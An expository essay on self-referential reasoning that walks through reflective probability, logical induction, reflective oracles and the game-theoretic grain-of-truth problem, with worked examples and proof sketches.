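Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the trick is technical, and that hiding the output makes the distribution less useful to an agent that wants to prove things about its own beliefs. According to a reply under the post, this matters less because the agent can learn the missing facts by conditioning on observations of its own behaviour, as long as the distribution is not dogmatically wrong about itself. That seems right for individual facts, but conditioning does not help with the general principle, because the agent assigns it probability zero.

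### Should the reasoner be coherent at all?

These constructions all keep coherence and give up exact self-knowledge. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued for the opposite choice. Suppose a rational reasoner always knows whether its probability for H is below ½. If the probability is below ½, the reasoner is certain of H, which is impossible because certainty means a probability of 1. If it is ½ or more, the reasoner is certain that H is false, so coherence requires its probability for H to be 0, which is a contradiction. Caie concluded that a rational reasoner may sometimes have to be incoherent.

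Caie also argued from accuracy, penalising the reasoner by the squared gap between probability and truth value, summed over H and its negation. A coherent reasoner does best by giving ½ to each. H is then false, and the penalty is ¼ + ¼ = ½. A reasoner that gives ½ to H and 1 to its negation receives a penalty of only ¼, although its probabilities add up to 1½.

Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that coherence does not cause the failure of introspection, and that Caie's accuracy criterion has its own problems. Which probabilities it favors depends on the scoring rule we pick, and in some cases following it also makes introspection fail. The criterion also conflicts with the older argument that a rational person should not accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The reasoner above would pay 50 cents for a bet on H and a dollar for a bet against it. Exactly one of these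 bets pays out a dollar, so the reasoner is certain to lose 50 cents.

Campbell-Moore's position looks stronger to me. Caie's criterion rewards the reasoner for how its beliefs change the facts, just as the squared penalty did for the bank forecaster. Anyone who wants the prior to be a fixed point has already rejected a criterion that does this.

Campbell-Moore also developed an alternative in *How to express self-referential probability*, which extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth to probabilities. Kripke's theory leaves paradoxical sentences undefined, and in Campbell-Moore's version some sentences have no definite probability, not even one that is definitely above 0 or definitely below 1. Campbell-Moore states introspection through a truth predicate, so the reasoner has to be certain of a claim about its own probability only when that claim is definitely true. Neither "Pr(H) < ½" nor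 its negation is definitely true, so the contradiction disappears. But a reasoner choosing between bets on H would have no single number to use. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) takes a more austere approach, examining which laws probability can obey in a language whose only non-mathematical symbol is the one for probability.

### Prices that no trader can beat

Even setting paradoxes aside, coherence requires a reasoner to be certain of every theorem from the start, however long the proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a standard that a computable reasoner can meet by refining its probabilities over time.

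"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile a slow process proves more and more theorems. Traders are computer programs that take the price history as input and output how many shares to buy or sell. One trader might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

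A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound. We calculate these gains and losses under every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would just price provability. Using all of these assignments instead lets a sentence that nobody can prove or refute have a positive price, and keeps the prices of a sentence and its negation adding up to one. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit.

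Such prices are hard to set because traders respond to them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will trade at every price. They therefore require the size of every order to vary continuously with prices, so that an arbitrarily small price difference cannot cause a large change in an order.

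Brouwer's theorem then finds the prices. Suppose there is only one trader, and at prices V it orders Tₛ(V) shares of sentence s, a negative number meaning a sale. Consider the map

F(V)(s) = V(s) + Tₛ(V), cut off at 0 and 1.

The map F raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever the trader sells. The trader's order mentions finitely many sentences, so F maps a finite-dimensional cube to itself. F is also continuous, so it has a fixed point. If the trader buys a sentence at the fixed point, its price must be 1, or F would raise it. If the trader sells a sentence there, its price must be 0, or F would lower it. The trader therefore pays a dollar for each share it buys, which is worth at most a dollar, and receives nothing for each share it sells, so it cannot profit in any possible world.

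For example, if a trader orders 10(½ − v) shares of χ at price v, the fixed point is v = ½, where it orders nothing. Applying F repeatedly would overshoot this price forever, just as the forecasts alternated around the regulator's threshold. Instead, the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist close to the fixed point, so the search always ends. Over all days, the trader's gains can total at most one dollar.

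The algorithm combines infinitely many traders into one. It gives each trader a series of budgets, scales back any order that could lose more than the budget allows, and adds the results with rapidly shrinking weights. More traders join each day. If any of them could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, but the prices are set so that it can't. The procedure is computable, unlike Christiano's distribution. Its prices converge to a coherent distribution, but no program can compute that limit.

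### What a logical inductor learns about itself

The introspection theorem resembles the reflection schema, but with an error that shrinks over time. It applies to any easily computed sequence that gives a sentence and an interval for each day. If the probability the reasoner assigns to the day's sentence is clearly inside the interval, the reasoner becomes nearly certain, on that same day, that it is inside. If the probability is clearly outside, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that it is outside. The margin needed for "clearly" shrinks to zero as the days pass. Unlike the schema, the theorem covers both directions, but only approximately.

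Let χₙ be the liar-like sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below ½. That price converges to ½ as n grows. Each χₙ is a claim about a finite computation, so the theorem-proving process will eventually settle it. On day n, however, the price is so close to ½ that no trader with limited precision can tell which side it is on well enough to profit.

According to the self-trust theorem, if the reasoner assumes on day n that a sentence's price on some much later day will be above 0.7, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.7. By a related theorem, today's price is roughly the price the reasoner expects on the later day, so it cannot predict which way it will change its mind. The self-trust theorem has to blur the threshold slightly because of the liar-like sentences. Such a sentence is false if its price is ½ or more on the day it refers to, so a reasoner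 that assumed the price would meet that exact threshold would have to give the sentence a probability of zero rather than at least ½.

This is more self-trust than a formal theory can have, since Gödel showed that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this limit by requiring well-calibrated confidence instead of proof.

### Acting on these beliefs

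Accurate beliefs about oneself don't guarantee good decisions. A comment under Yudkowsky's announcement applies Christiano's distribution to a simple choice. Let G′ be true exactly if its own probability is below 0.1, so that P(G′) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G′ is false and 0 if it is true, while option B always pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average. The agent may nevertheless be certain that it will choose B, giving A only an infinitesimal probability. The schema hardly constrains beliefs conditional on such an unlikely event, so the agent can believe that G′ would probably be true if it chose A. It then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it believed it would.

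Christiano's logic also fails the procrastination paradox, according to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. In the paradox, each agent in an endless line presses a button only if it is not certain that a later agent will. All of them can be certain that a later agent will press it, in which case none of them does, and their beliefs are false even though each agent's belief is consistent with the next agent's.

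Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical induction was not designed for making decisions. Their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and cannot decide which questions deserve more thought. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and an agent may have to act before then. Some limitations would remain even with better engineering. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that are coherent, avoid unfounded certainty, and become certain of every general law of arithmetic once all its instances have been confirmed.

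The standard also doesn't constrain the reasoner's prior, which is its prices on the first day. If we replace the prices of the first million days with any others, the sequence still counts as a logical inductor, because a trader's gains over finitely many days are limited.

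## How can a program predict a program that is predicting it?

A reasoner that shares its world with other reasoners has to predict what they will do while they try to predict what it will do. If we describe all of them as programs, the question is whether one program can work out the output of a second program that is working out the output of the first.

### Matching pennies between programs

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles*, by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, considers two programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's source code. The first program could run the second to see what it will do, and then match it. But if the second also runs the first, each simulation starts another, and neither program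 ever makes a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to deduce which cup Westley has poisoned by thinking about what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

A cleverer method of prediction would not help. Suppose each program could predict the other correctly without running it. Both are deterministic, so the first program plays either heads or tails. If it plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first would have predicted that and played tails too. The same argument rules out tails. The economist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

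Giving both players a halting oracle, which determines whether a given ordinary program ever stops, would not help either. A player with this oracle can predict an ordinary program by checking that it stops and then running it. But the opponent also has the oracle, so it is not an ordinary program, and the oracle does not cover it. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use a halting oracle, but it would not cover players that use the stronger oracle itself.

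In game theory, the players randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the only equilibrium here is for both to choose heads with probability ½. But this approach requires us to list the players first and treat them differently from everything else in the world. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted players to be ordinary parts of the environment, like rocks or clouds, and still to predict each other.

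### An oracle that may randomise at the threshold

Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult an oracle O, and suppose for now that M always stops and outputs 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

P(M outputs 1) > p implies that O answers 1 with certainty, and

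P(M outputs 1) < p implies that O answers 0 with certainty.

When the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds. Calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query, so a table listing each query's probability of the answer 1 describes the oracle completely.

M may itself consult O, so a reflective oracle is a fixed point: a table that is correct about the programs that use it.

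The contrarian program C queries the oracle on whether C outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that C outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, making 1 − q = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, making 1 − q = 1, also a contradiction. So q = ½. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query by tossing a fair coin. If C used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

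The contrarian program C resembles the sentence H from Christiano's probabilistic logic, but an outsider could tell that H was false even though the reasoner gave it probability ½. C really does output 1 with probability ½, so a forecast of ½ is also accurate from an outsider's point of view.

A more careful contrarian might try to find its own output probability exactly by asking many questions. Asking about 0.499 and 0.501 can show that the probability lies between them, and closer thresholds narrow the range. But if the probability is exactly ½, the answer at ½ may be random, and no finite number of other questions can rule out every number slightly above ½. So a program can estimate its own output probability to any accuracy, but it cannot switch its behaviour at an exact value.

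### Why a reflective oracle exists

In the obvious existence proof, which takes a table of answers, runs every program with it, and returns the answers that are then correct, the resulting probabilities can jump. For example, a program L might repeat one question until the oracle answers 1, and then output 1. If each call returns 1 with probability q, L eventually outputs 1 with probability 1 for every positive q, however small, but runs forever when q = 0.

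The proof in *Reflective Oracles* avoids this by following programs one step at a time. It treats the contents of a program's memory as part of the program, so whatever remains to be run after one step is another program. It then uses two tables, query and eval. The entry query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1. The set of all such pairs is convex, and it is compact if convergence means that each entry converges.

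The map Φ sends each pair (query, eval) to a set of acceptable new pairs (query′, eval′). The new answers must be correct according to the old eval, so query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p. The condition on eval′(M) depends on M's first step.

| First step of M | Condition on eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary computation, leaving program N | Equals eval(N) |
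| A coin toss, leaving N with probability r and N′ otherwise | Equals r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′) |
| Stopping with output 1 | Equals 1 |
| Stopping with output 0 | Equals 0 |
| Stopping with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| The query (K, p), leaving N after the answer 0 and N′ after the answer 1 | Equals (1 − q)·eval(N) + q·eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |

Each condition applies to one entry of the new tables and either fixes its value or allows any value from 0 to 1. The set of acceptable pairs is therefore a box, possibly flat in some directions, so it is non-empty and convex. As with the regulator, convexity depends on allowing random answers at the threshold.

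To show that Φ has a closed graph, suppose that a sequence of pairs converges to (query, eval), and that acceptable responses to them converge to (query′, eval′). The conditions on eval′ are equations whose right-hand sides depend continuously on at most three old entries, so they still hold in the limit. The conditions on query′ also hold in the limit, by the same argument about strict inequalities as in Christiano's proof. If eval(M) > p, all sufficiently late responses have query′(M, p) = 1, and so does their limit. If eval(M) = p, there is no condition to check. Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, notes that checking sequences is enough because the tables have only countably many entries.

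The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair that is an acceptable response to itself. We still have to check that its eval table describes what programs really do. By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. At T = 0 these bounds are just 0 and 1, and the table's conditions carry them from each step to the next. As T grows, we get

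P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

If M always stops with 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal and eval(M) is the true probability. The conditions on query are then exactly the conditions for the oracle to be reflective.

For the contrarian program, the conditions reduce to eval(C) = 1 − q, where q must be correct about eval(C), and the only solution is q = ½. For the program L, they give eval(L) = (1 − q)·eval(L) + q. When q is positive, this forces eval(L) = 1. When q = 0, it reduces to eval(L) = eval(L), so any value is acceptable, including the value 1 that holds for every positive q. This fills in the jump, but it also lets eval assign an output probability to a program that never outputs anything.

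### Programs that never answer

In the earlier example, a program outputs 1 with probability ½, outputs 0 with probability ¼, and otherwise gets stuck. The bounds allow eval(M) to be anything from ½ to ¾. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below ½ and 0 for thresholds above ¾, and it switches somewhere in between. If it switches at 0.6, it treats the program as one that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. This assignment of the lost probability to definite outputs is the oracle's completion of the program.

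Leike and his coauthors used a looser definition, under which the oracle may answer in any way for thresholds between ½ and ¾. The later work on limit-computable grains of truth returned to a single switching point, which makes programs with more than two possible outputs easier to handle. Each output gets its own switching point, and these must add up to one. Completion depends on the program as well as on its output probabilities, so an oracle may complete two programs differently even if they behave identically.

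An oracle that could report when a program gets stuck would be more informative, but no oracle can do this for programs that consult it. Fallenstein describes a program that asks the oracle whether it will run forever, and does so if and only if the oracle says it won't. Completion avoids the paradox because the oracle's answers don't reveal whether a program is stuck. If the oracle answers 1 about a program, the program may output 1, or it may be stuck and the oracle may have assigned its lost probability to 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no program that must work with every reflective oracle can use one to solve the halting problem for ordinary programs.

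A program can still produce outputs with exactly the completed probabilities. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, Sam Eisenstat (2017) gives a method that repeatedly halves an interval. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1, asks the oracle about the midpoint, and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the program outputs the oracle's answer and stops. If it lands tails, the program keeps the upper half if the answer was 1 or the lower half if it was 0, and repeats.

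Suppose that eval(M) is 5/8. The oracle answers 1 at the first midpoint, ½, so the procedure stops with output 1 half the time. Otherwise it asks about ¾, the oracle answers 0, and it stops with output 0 in a further quarter of cases. The next midpoint is 5/8 itself, where the oracle may answer either way. If it answers 1, heads gives output 1, and tails eventually gives output 0 because all later answers are 0. If it answers 0, heads gives output 0, and tails eventually gives output 1 because all later answers are 1. The remaining quarter therefore splits evenly between the two outputs, and the total probability of output 1 is ½ + ⅛ = 5/8. The procedure stops with probability one even if M never does, because it consults the oracle about M without running M.

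Fallenstein's version of the oracle covers programs that print an endless sequence of bits, and it fills in the rest of the sequence for any program that stops printing. This makes it convenient for defining universal priors.

### Choosing an action with one question

An agent can use a reflective oracle to make decisions as well as predictions. *Reflective Oracles* describes the agent's world as a program W that contains the agent's program A. If the agent is uncertain about the world, W can begin by sampling a hypothesis from the agent's prior. For each action a, let W(a) be W with the agent's output replaced by a. Causal decision theory recommends the action a with the higher expected utility in W(a).

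The agent can't find that action by running W(0) and W(1), because the world may contain other agents who are running simulations of it. Instead, it asks about a program E. Scale all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let u₁ and u₀ be the utilities that result from running W(1) and W(0). E runs both and then outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

Averaged over the world's randomness, this is above ½ if action 1 has the higher expected utility and below ½ if action 0 does. The agent queries the oracle once, with (E, ½), and takes the action it returns. If both actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and then so does the agent.

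Suppose the agent receives $20 (utility 1) for action 0 and $15 (utility 0.75) for action 1. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

An agent that makes one query always stops, so other programs can include it in their world models without risking an infinite loop. Each agent's E contains the other agents, whose queries refer to their own E programs, but the agents only pass these programs to the oracle as code.

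### Agents that play a Nash equilibrium

Suppose several such agents are in the same world. Each agent takes action 1 with the same probability that the oracle answers 1 to its query. Since separate calls to the oracle are independent, each agent faces opponents who randomise independently of one another. The oracle is reflective on these queries exactly when every agent takes the better action if there is one, and randomises only if both are equally good. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

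In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads and give winning a utility of 1. If the second agent plays heads with probability s₂, the first agent expects s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so its program E₁ outputs 1 with probability

(s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂.

The first agent in effect asks whether the second will play heads with probability above ½, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The same calculation shows that E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above ½, the first agent would always play heads and the second would always play tails, so s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below ½, the first would always play tails and the second would always play heads, so s₂ would be 1. So s₂ must be ½. s₁ must also be ½, since otherwise the second agent would have a strictly better action and would always play it. The agents do not need coins of their own, because the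 oracle's random answers provide the randomness.

Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. This uses a stronger form of the existence theorem, in which we fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and can still find an oracle that is reflective on all the others. The stronger form holds because the proof still works when some entries of the query table are constants.

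Given an equilibrium in which agent i takes action 1 with probability sᵢ, let the oracle answer 1 to that agent's query with the same probability. If sᵢ is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent's two actions must be equally good, so Eᵢ outputs 1 with probability ½ and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. If sᵢ = 1, action 1 is at least as good as action 0, so an answer of 1 is correct. The case sᵢ = 0 is similar. These answers therefore also meet the conditions, so the oracle is reflective on every query.

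Two drivers who must choose the same side of the road have three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with even odds. Each equilibrium corresponds to at least one reflective oracle, and the agents' programs are the same in all three cases. Fallenstein accepted, in reply to a comment under an earlier post, that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle". The theorem also relies on all the agents consulting the same oracle. Two drivers with different reflective oracles could crash, since one oracle might predict that both will keep left and the other that both will keep right.

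The construction shows that agents who are ordinary parts of the world can predict each other consistently, but it doesn't explain how they would come to agree on one set of predictions. It therefore does less than the paper's subtitle, *A Foundation for Classical Game Theory*, suggests.

The agents also inherit a weakness of causal decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These agents always defect, even against an exact copy of themselves, because W(a) replaces one agent's action and leaves the copy's unchanged. Fallenstein acknowledged this and said it wasn't meant as a desirable feature.

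### Why the diagonal argument fails

The contrarian program is a diagonal argument, like Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. William Lawvere showed in 1969 that such arguments share a common form. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, presents it with a table whose rows and columns have the same labels. Write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x, and suppose that every function from labels to entries appears as a row. Let g be any map from entries to entries. Applying g along the diagonal gives the function h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which must be some row a. In column a of that row,

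E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),

so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

If a map on the table's entries has no fixed point, the table is incomplete. When the entries are 0 and 1, the map that swaps them has no fixed point, which gives Cantor's theorem. The same argument shows that no program can compute a table whose rows include every computable function with values 0 and 1.

If the entries are probabilities, the swap becomes p → 1 − p, which leaves ½ unchanged. More generally, every continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so a diagonal argument that uses only continuous maps cannot rule out the table. Points on a circle would not work as entries, because rotating a circle moves every point.

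That observation led to a question about a space X of agents, each of whom observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions. A policy is a continuous function from X to [0, 1] that gives the probability of the first action for each agent observed. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant asked whether there is a space X with a continuous map from agents to policies that reaches every policy. This question became known as the converse Lawvere problem because it concerns whether a table of the kind in Lawvere's theorem exists when every map from entries to entries has a fixed point.

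Eisenstat showed that the map cannot be a homeomorphism (a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions). If it were, Lawvere's argument would give a fixed point for every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, and that fixed point would vary continuously with the function, which is impossible. For example, if a bank's response curve has several self-consistent forecasts, gradually shifting the curve can make the chosen forecast disappear, forcing a jump to another.

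A commenter under Garrabrant's post raised a different problem, that continuity already rules out perfect play in matching pennies. The best response to an opponent who plays heads with a fixed probability jumps as that probability passes ½. McCallum (2020) later argued in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, using the standard axioms of set theory, that no space X meets Garrabrant's requirements if the space of policies has the usual topology for function spaces.

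Eisenstat answered the question "in spirit" by replacing continuity with computability relative to a reflective oracle. His construction is a table with one numbered row for each program that can consult the oracle. The entry in row i and column n is the completed probability that program i outputs 1 on input n. A program computes a function g if it always stops and outputs 1 with probability g(n) on each input n. Such a program has no lost probability to reassign, so completing it changes nothing, and g appears as a row of the table. An oracle program can also compute the whole table, using Eisenstat's halving procedure.

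We can now repeat the diagonal argument. Consider the program that takes an input n, samples from the completion of program n on input n, and outputs the opposite. This program has some number i. On input i, its probability of outputting 1 must be a fixed point of p → 1 − p, so it is ½.

A map without a fixed point must be discontinuous, like the rule of the regulator who steps in whenever the forecast is at least ½. Oracle programs can apply only continuous maps to another program's probability. They cannot apply the regulator's rule, because they would have to distinguish exactly ½ from numbers just below it.

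Eisenstat also reversed the argument to recover Brouwer's theorem. Any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself is computable with some oracle, and we can build a reflective oracle on top of that one. Lawvere's argument then gives the map a fixed point. Eisenstat notes that this proof is circular, because it relies on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's, to show that reflective oracles exist.

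Eisenstat expected that the analogy could be made exact in a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) builds a closely related topos from a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that Joseph Miller discovered. If program n computes a number from this sequence, and the result doesn't depend on how we write the sequence down, then that number is already the nth entry. Inside this topos, a list numbered by the whole numbers can contain every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, so Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. But the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false, does not hold there. Miller's sequence comes from an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, as reflective oracles do.

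## Can a reasoner's prior include reasoners like itself?

The agents that played a Nash equilibrium with the help of a reflective oracle had nothing to learn, because each had a complete description of its world, including the other agents' programs. A reasoner who meets a stranger has only a prior over what the stranger might do. Game theorists usually study this situation as a repeated game, in which the same players meet round after round and later rounds count for less. A strategy gives a probability for each possible next move after every possible history of play.

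*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which players in a repeated game learn to predict each other. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to the resulting beliefs. If every prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, then everyone's predictions of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result also holds under the slightly weaker condition that each player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the actual strategies, including events that concern the whole infinite future. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs.

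The grain of truth problem is to find a set of strategies, and priors over that set, whose best responses are also in the set. This is difficult because a player's best response depends on the player's prior, and the opponent's prior has to include that best response.

A set containing a single Nash equilibrium solves the problem trivially, because the players already know what everyone will do. The set of all strategies is too large to learn because, as in Putnam's argument against computable predictors, for any prediction rule there is a strategy that always makes a move to which the rule gives a probability of ½ or less.

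Small sets tend to fail because learning makes a player more flexible than the opponents it imagines. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers players of matching pennies who each believe that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. Suppose the first player, who wins when the coins match, opens with heads, and the second opens with tails. The first player now thinks the second either always plays tails or tosses a coin, so the best reply is tails. The second thinks the first either always plays heads or tosses a coin, so the best reply is also tails. Both play tails in the second round, and the first player wins. The second player has now seen both heads and tails, so only the fair coin hypothesis is left, and a player facing a fair coin has no reason to change. The second player can therefore keep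 playing tails and lose every round from then on, while still giving the next tails a probability of ½.

### Grim triggers

Kalai and Lehrer found a small set of strategies that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Let the strategy gₜ cooperate until round t and defect from then on, and let g∞ never be the first to defect. All these strategies are grim triggers, meaning that they defect forever after anyone defects.

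If a player believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies, the best response to any defection is to defect in every later round, because the opponent will do so whatever happens. The only other decision is when to defect first. Suppose the player is sure that the opponent uses g₁₀. Defecting first in round 9 earns 4 in that round and 1 in round 10, while waiting until round 10 earns 3 and then 1. Defecting first in round 8 earns 4 in that round and 1 in round 9, instead of 3 and then 4, which is worse unless the next round counts for less than a third as much as the current one. So the best response is g₉, which is also a grim trigger. For any prior over the set, some grim trigger is a best response.

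When two such players meet, either someone defects and both correctly expect defection from then on, or cooperation continues and both grow more confident that it will last. But the set suits only this game, and its priors exclude opponents who forgive, so an opponent who punished a defection once and then cooperated again would contradict every hypothesis the player has.

### Twenty-two years to a larger set

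The first rich solution came from work on reflective oracles. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor extended these oracles from single games to agents that plan over long sequences of actions. Jan Leike and colleagues then proved that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out the best strategy for any prior that a program can approximate from below. A world containing several such Bayesian agents is therefore in the class of worlds that each agent considers possible. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also contains this result.

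This did not fully settle the original problem. The 2016 convergence theorem covered agents that do not know which game they are playing and explore it by Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and play best responses. The 2016 paper suggested that its methods would also cover such players, but it did not construct the required class of strategies or give a proof. It also said that every player must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor supplied the class and the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

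### Strategies that share an oracle

Suppose every program can consult the same reflective oracle. A program that reads the history of play and always outputs a move defines a strategy. If a program sometimes fails to output a move, the oracle's completion assigns the missing probability to moves. Every program therefore gives a proper strategy, and listing the programs lists the whole class of strategies, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. No algorithm can list only the ordinary computable strategies, but this class includes all of them because completion doesn't change programs that always output a move.

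Best responses to strategies in this class are also in the class. When a player in a computable game models each opponent as a strategy in the class, the game and these opponents form an environment that takes in the player's moves and returns observations and rewards. A program with the oracle can estimate each opponent's probabilities to any accuracy, so it can also estimate the environment's.

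The program can then estimate the value of a move, meaning the expected discounted reward if the player makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards. Distant rounds make little difference because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rounds are discounted. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rounds after round 100 have less than 0.00003 of the total weight. The program can therefore estimate the value to any desired accuracy by planning over enough rounds.

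Even arbitrarily accurate estimates cannot show that two moves are exactly tied. The player therefore chooses as the agents in *Reflective Oracles* do, with a single oracle query that compares the two values. If the moves are tied, the oracle may answer at random, and either move is a best response. A program with access to the oracle can do all of this, so the best response belongs to the class.

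This extends the earlier equilibrium result from single games to games with many rounds, again for players who know each other's programs. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that use their own source code, lets the programs refer to one another circularly. The resulting strategies are best responses even after players have departed from them.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

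Players who don't know each other's strategies need a prior over the whole class of strategies. Their best responses stay in the class only if the predictions from this prior also come from a strategy in the class.

Give each strategy πᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Let x be the opponent's moves so far, and define

ξ(x) = w₁π₁(x) + w₂π₂(x) + …

These probabilities also depend on the player's own moves, which the notation leaves out. If the weights add up to exactly 1 and a program can estimate them, ξ is already in the class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had shown this by rejection sampling. Their procedure picks a strategy at random according to the weights and lets it generate a sequence of moves. If the sequence matches x, the procedure outputs the strategy's next move. Otherwise, it starts again.

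Weights that favour simple strategies, as in Solomonoff induction, often add up to less than 1, and a program may be able to approximate them only from below. Rejection sampling then fails. The most direct alternative also fails, because it requires approximating each move's probability from below. In this method, a program gives each move a share of the interval from 0 to 1, which grows as the estimate of the move's probability rises. It then draws a random number digit by digit and outputs a move once the number is certain to lie in that move's share. If the number lands where no move ever gets a share, the program runs forever. The mixture's probability for the next move a is ξ(xa)/ξ(x), and, as with Solomonoff's predictions, the estimate of this ratio can fall even while the estimates of ξ(xa) and ξ(x) both rise.

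Wyeth and his coauthors get round this with a program Q that refers to its own source code. Write ζ(x) for the probability that Q gives to the sequence x after the oracle has completed it. Q outputs the next move a with probability

ξ(xa)/ζ(x).

The denominator is now Q's own completed prediction. The oracle lets Q estimate ζ(x) to any accuracy from above and below without running Q, so only the estimate of the numerator is still rising. Q can therefore approximate the ratio from below and sample from it.

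We still have to check that these ratios are possible probabilities, and that ζ dominates the class. Both follow if ζ(x) ≥ ξ(x) for every sequence x, which we can prove one move at a time:

1. Before the first move, ζ is 1 and ξ is the sum of the weights, which is at most 1.
2. If ζ(x) ≥ ξ(x), the ratios for all possible next moves add up to ξ(x)/ζ(x), which is at most 1. Any shortfall is the probability that Q gets stuck.
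3. Completion can only add to Q's probability for each move. So the completed probability of a, given x, is at least ξ(xa)/ζ(x).
4. Multiplying by ζ(x) gives ζ(xa) ≥ ξ(xa), so the inequality also holds after the next move.

ξ(x) is at least as large as each of its terms, so ζ(x) ≥ wᵢπᵢ(x) for every strategy πᵢ in the class. The denominator is never zero because the class includes tossing a fair coin, which gives every finite sequence positive probability. ζ is also the completed output of an oracle program, so it belongs to the class it dominates.

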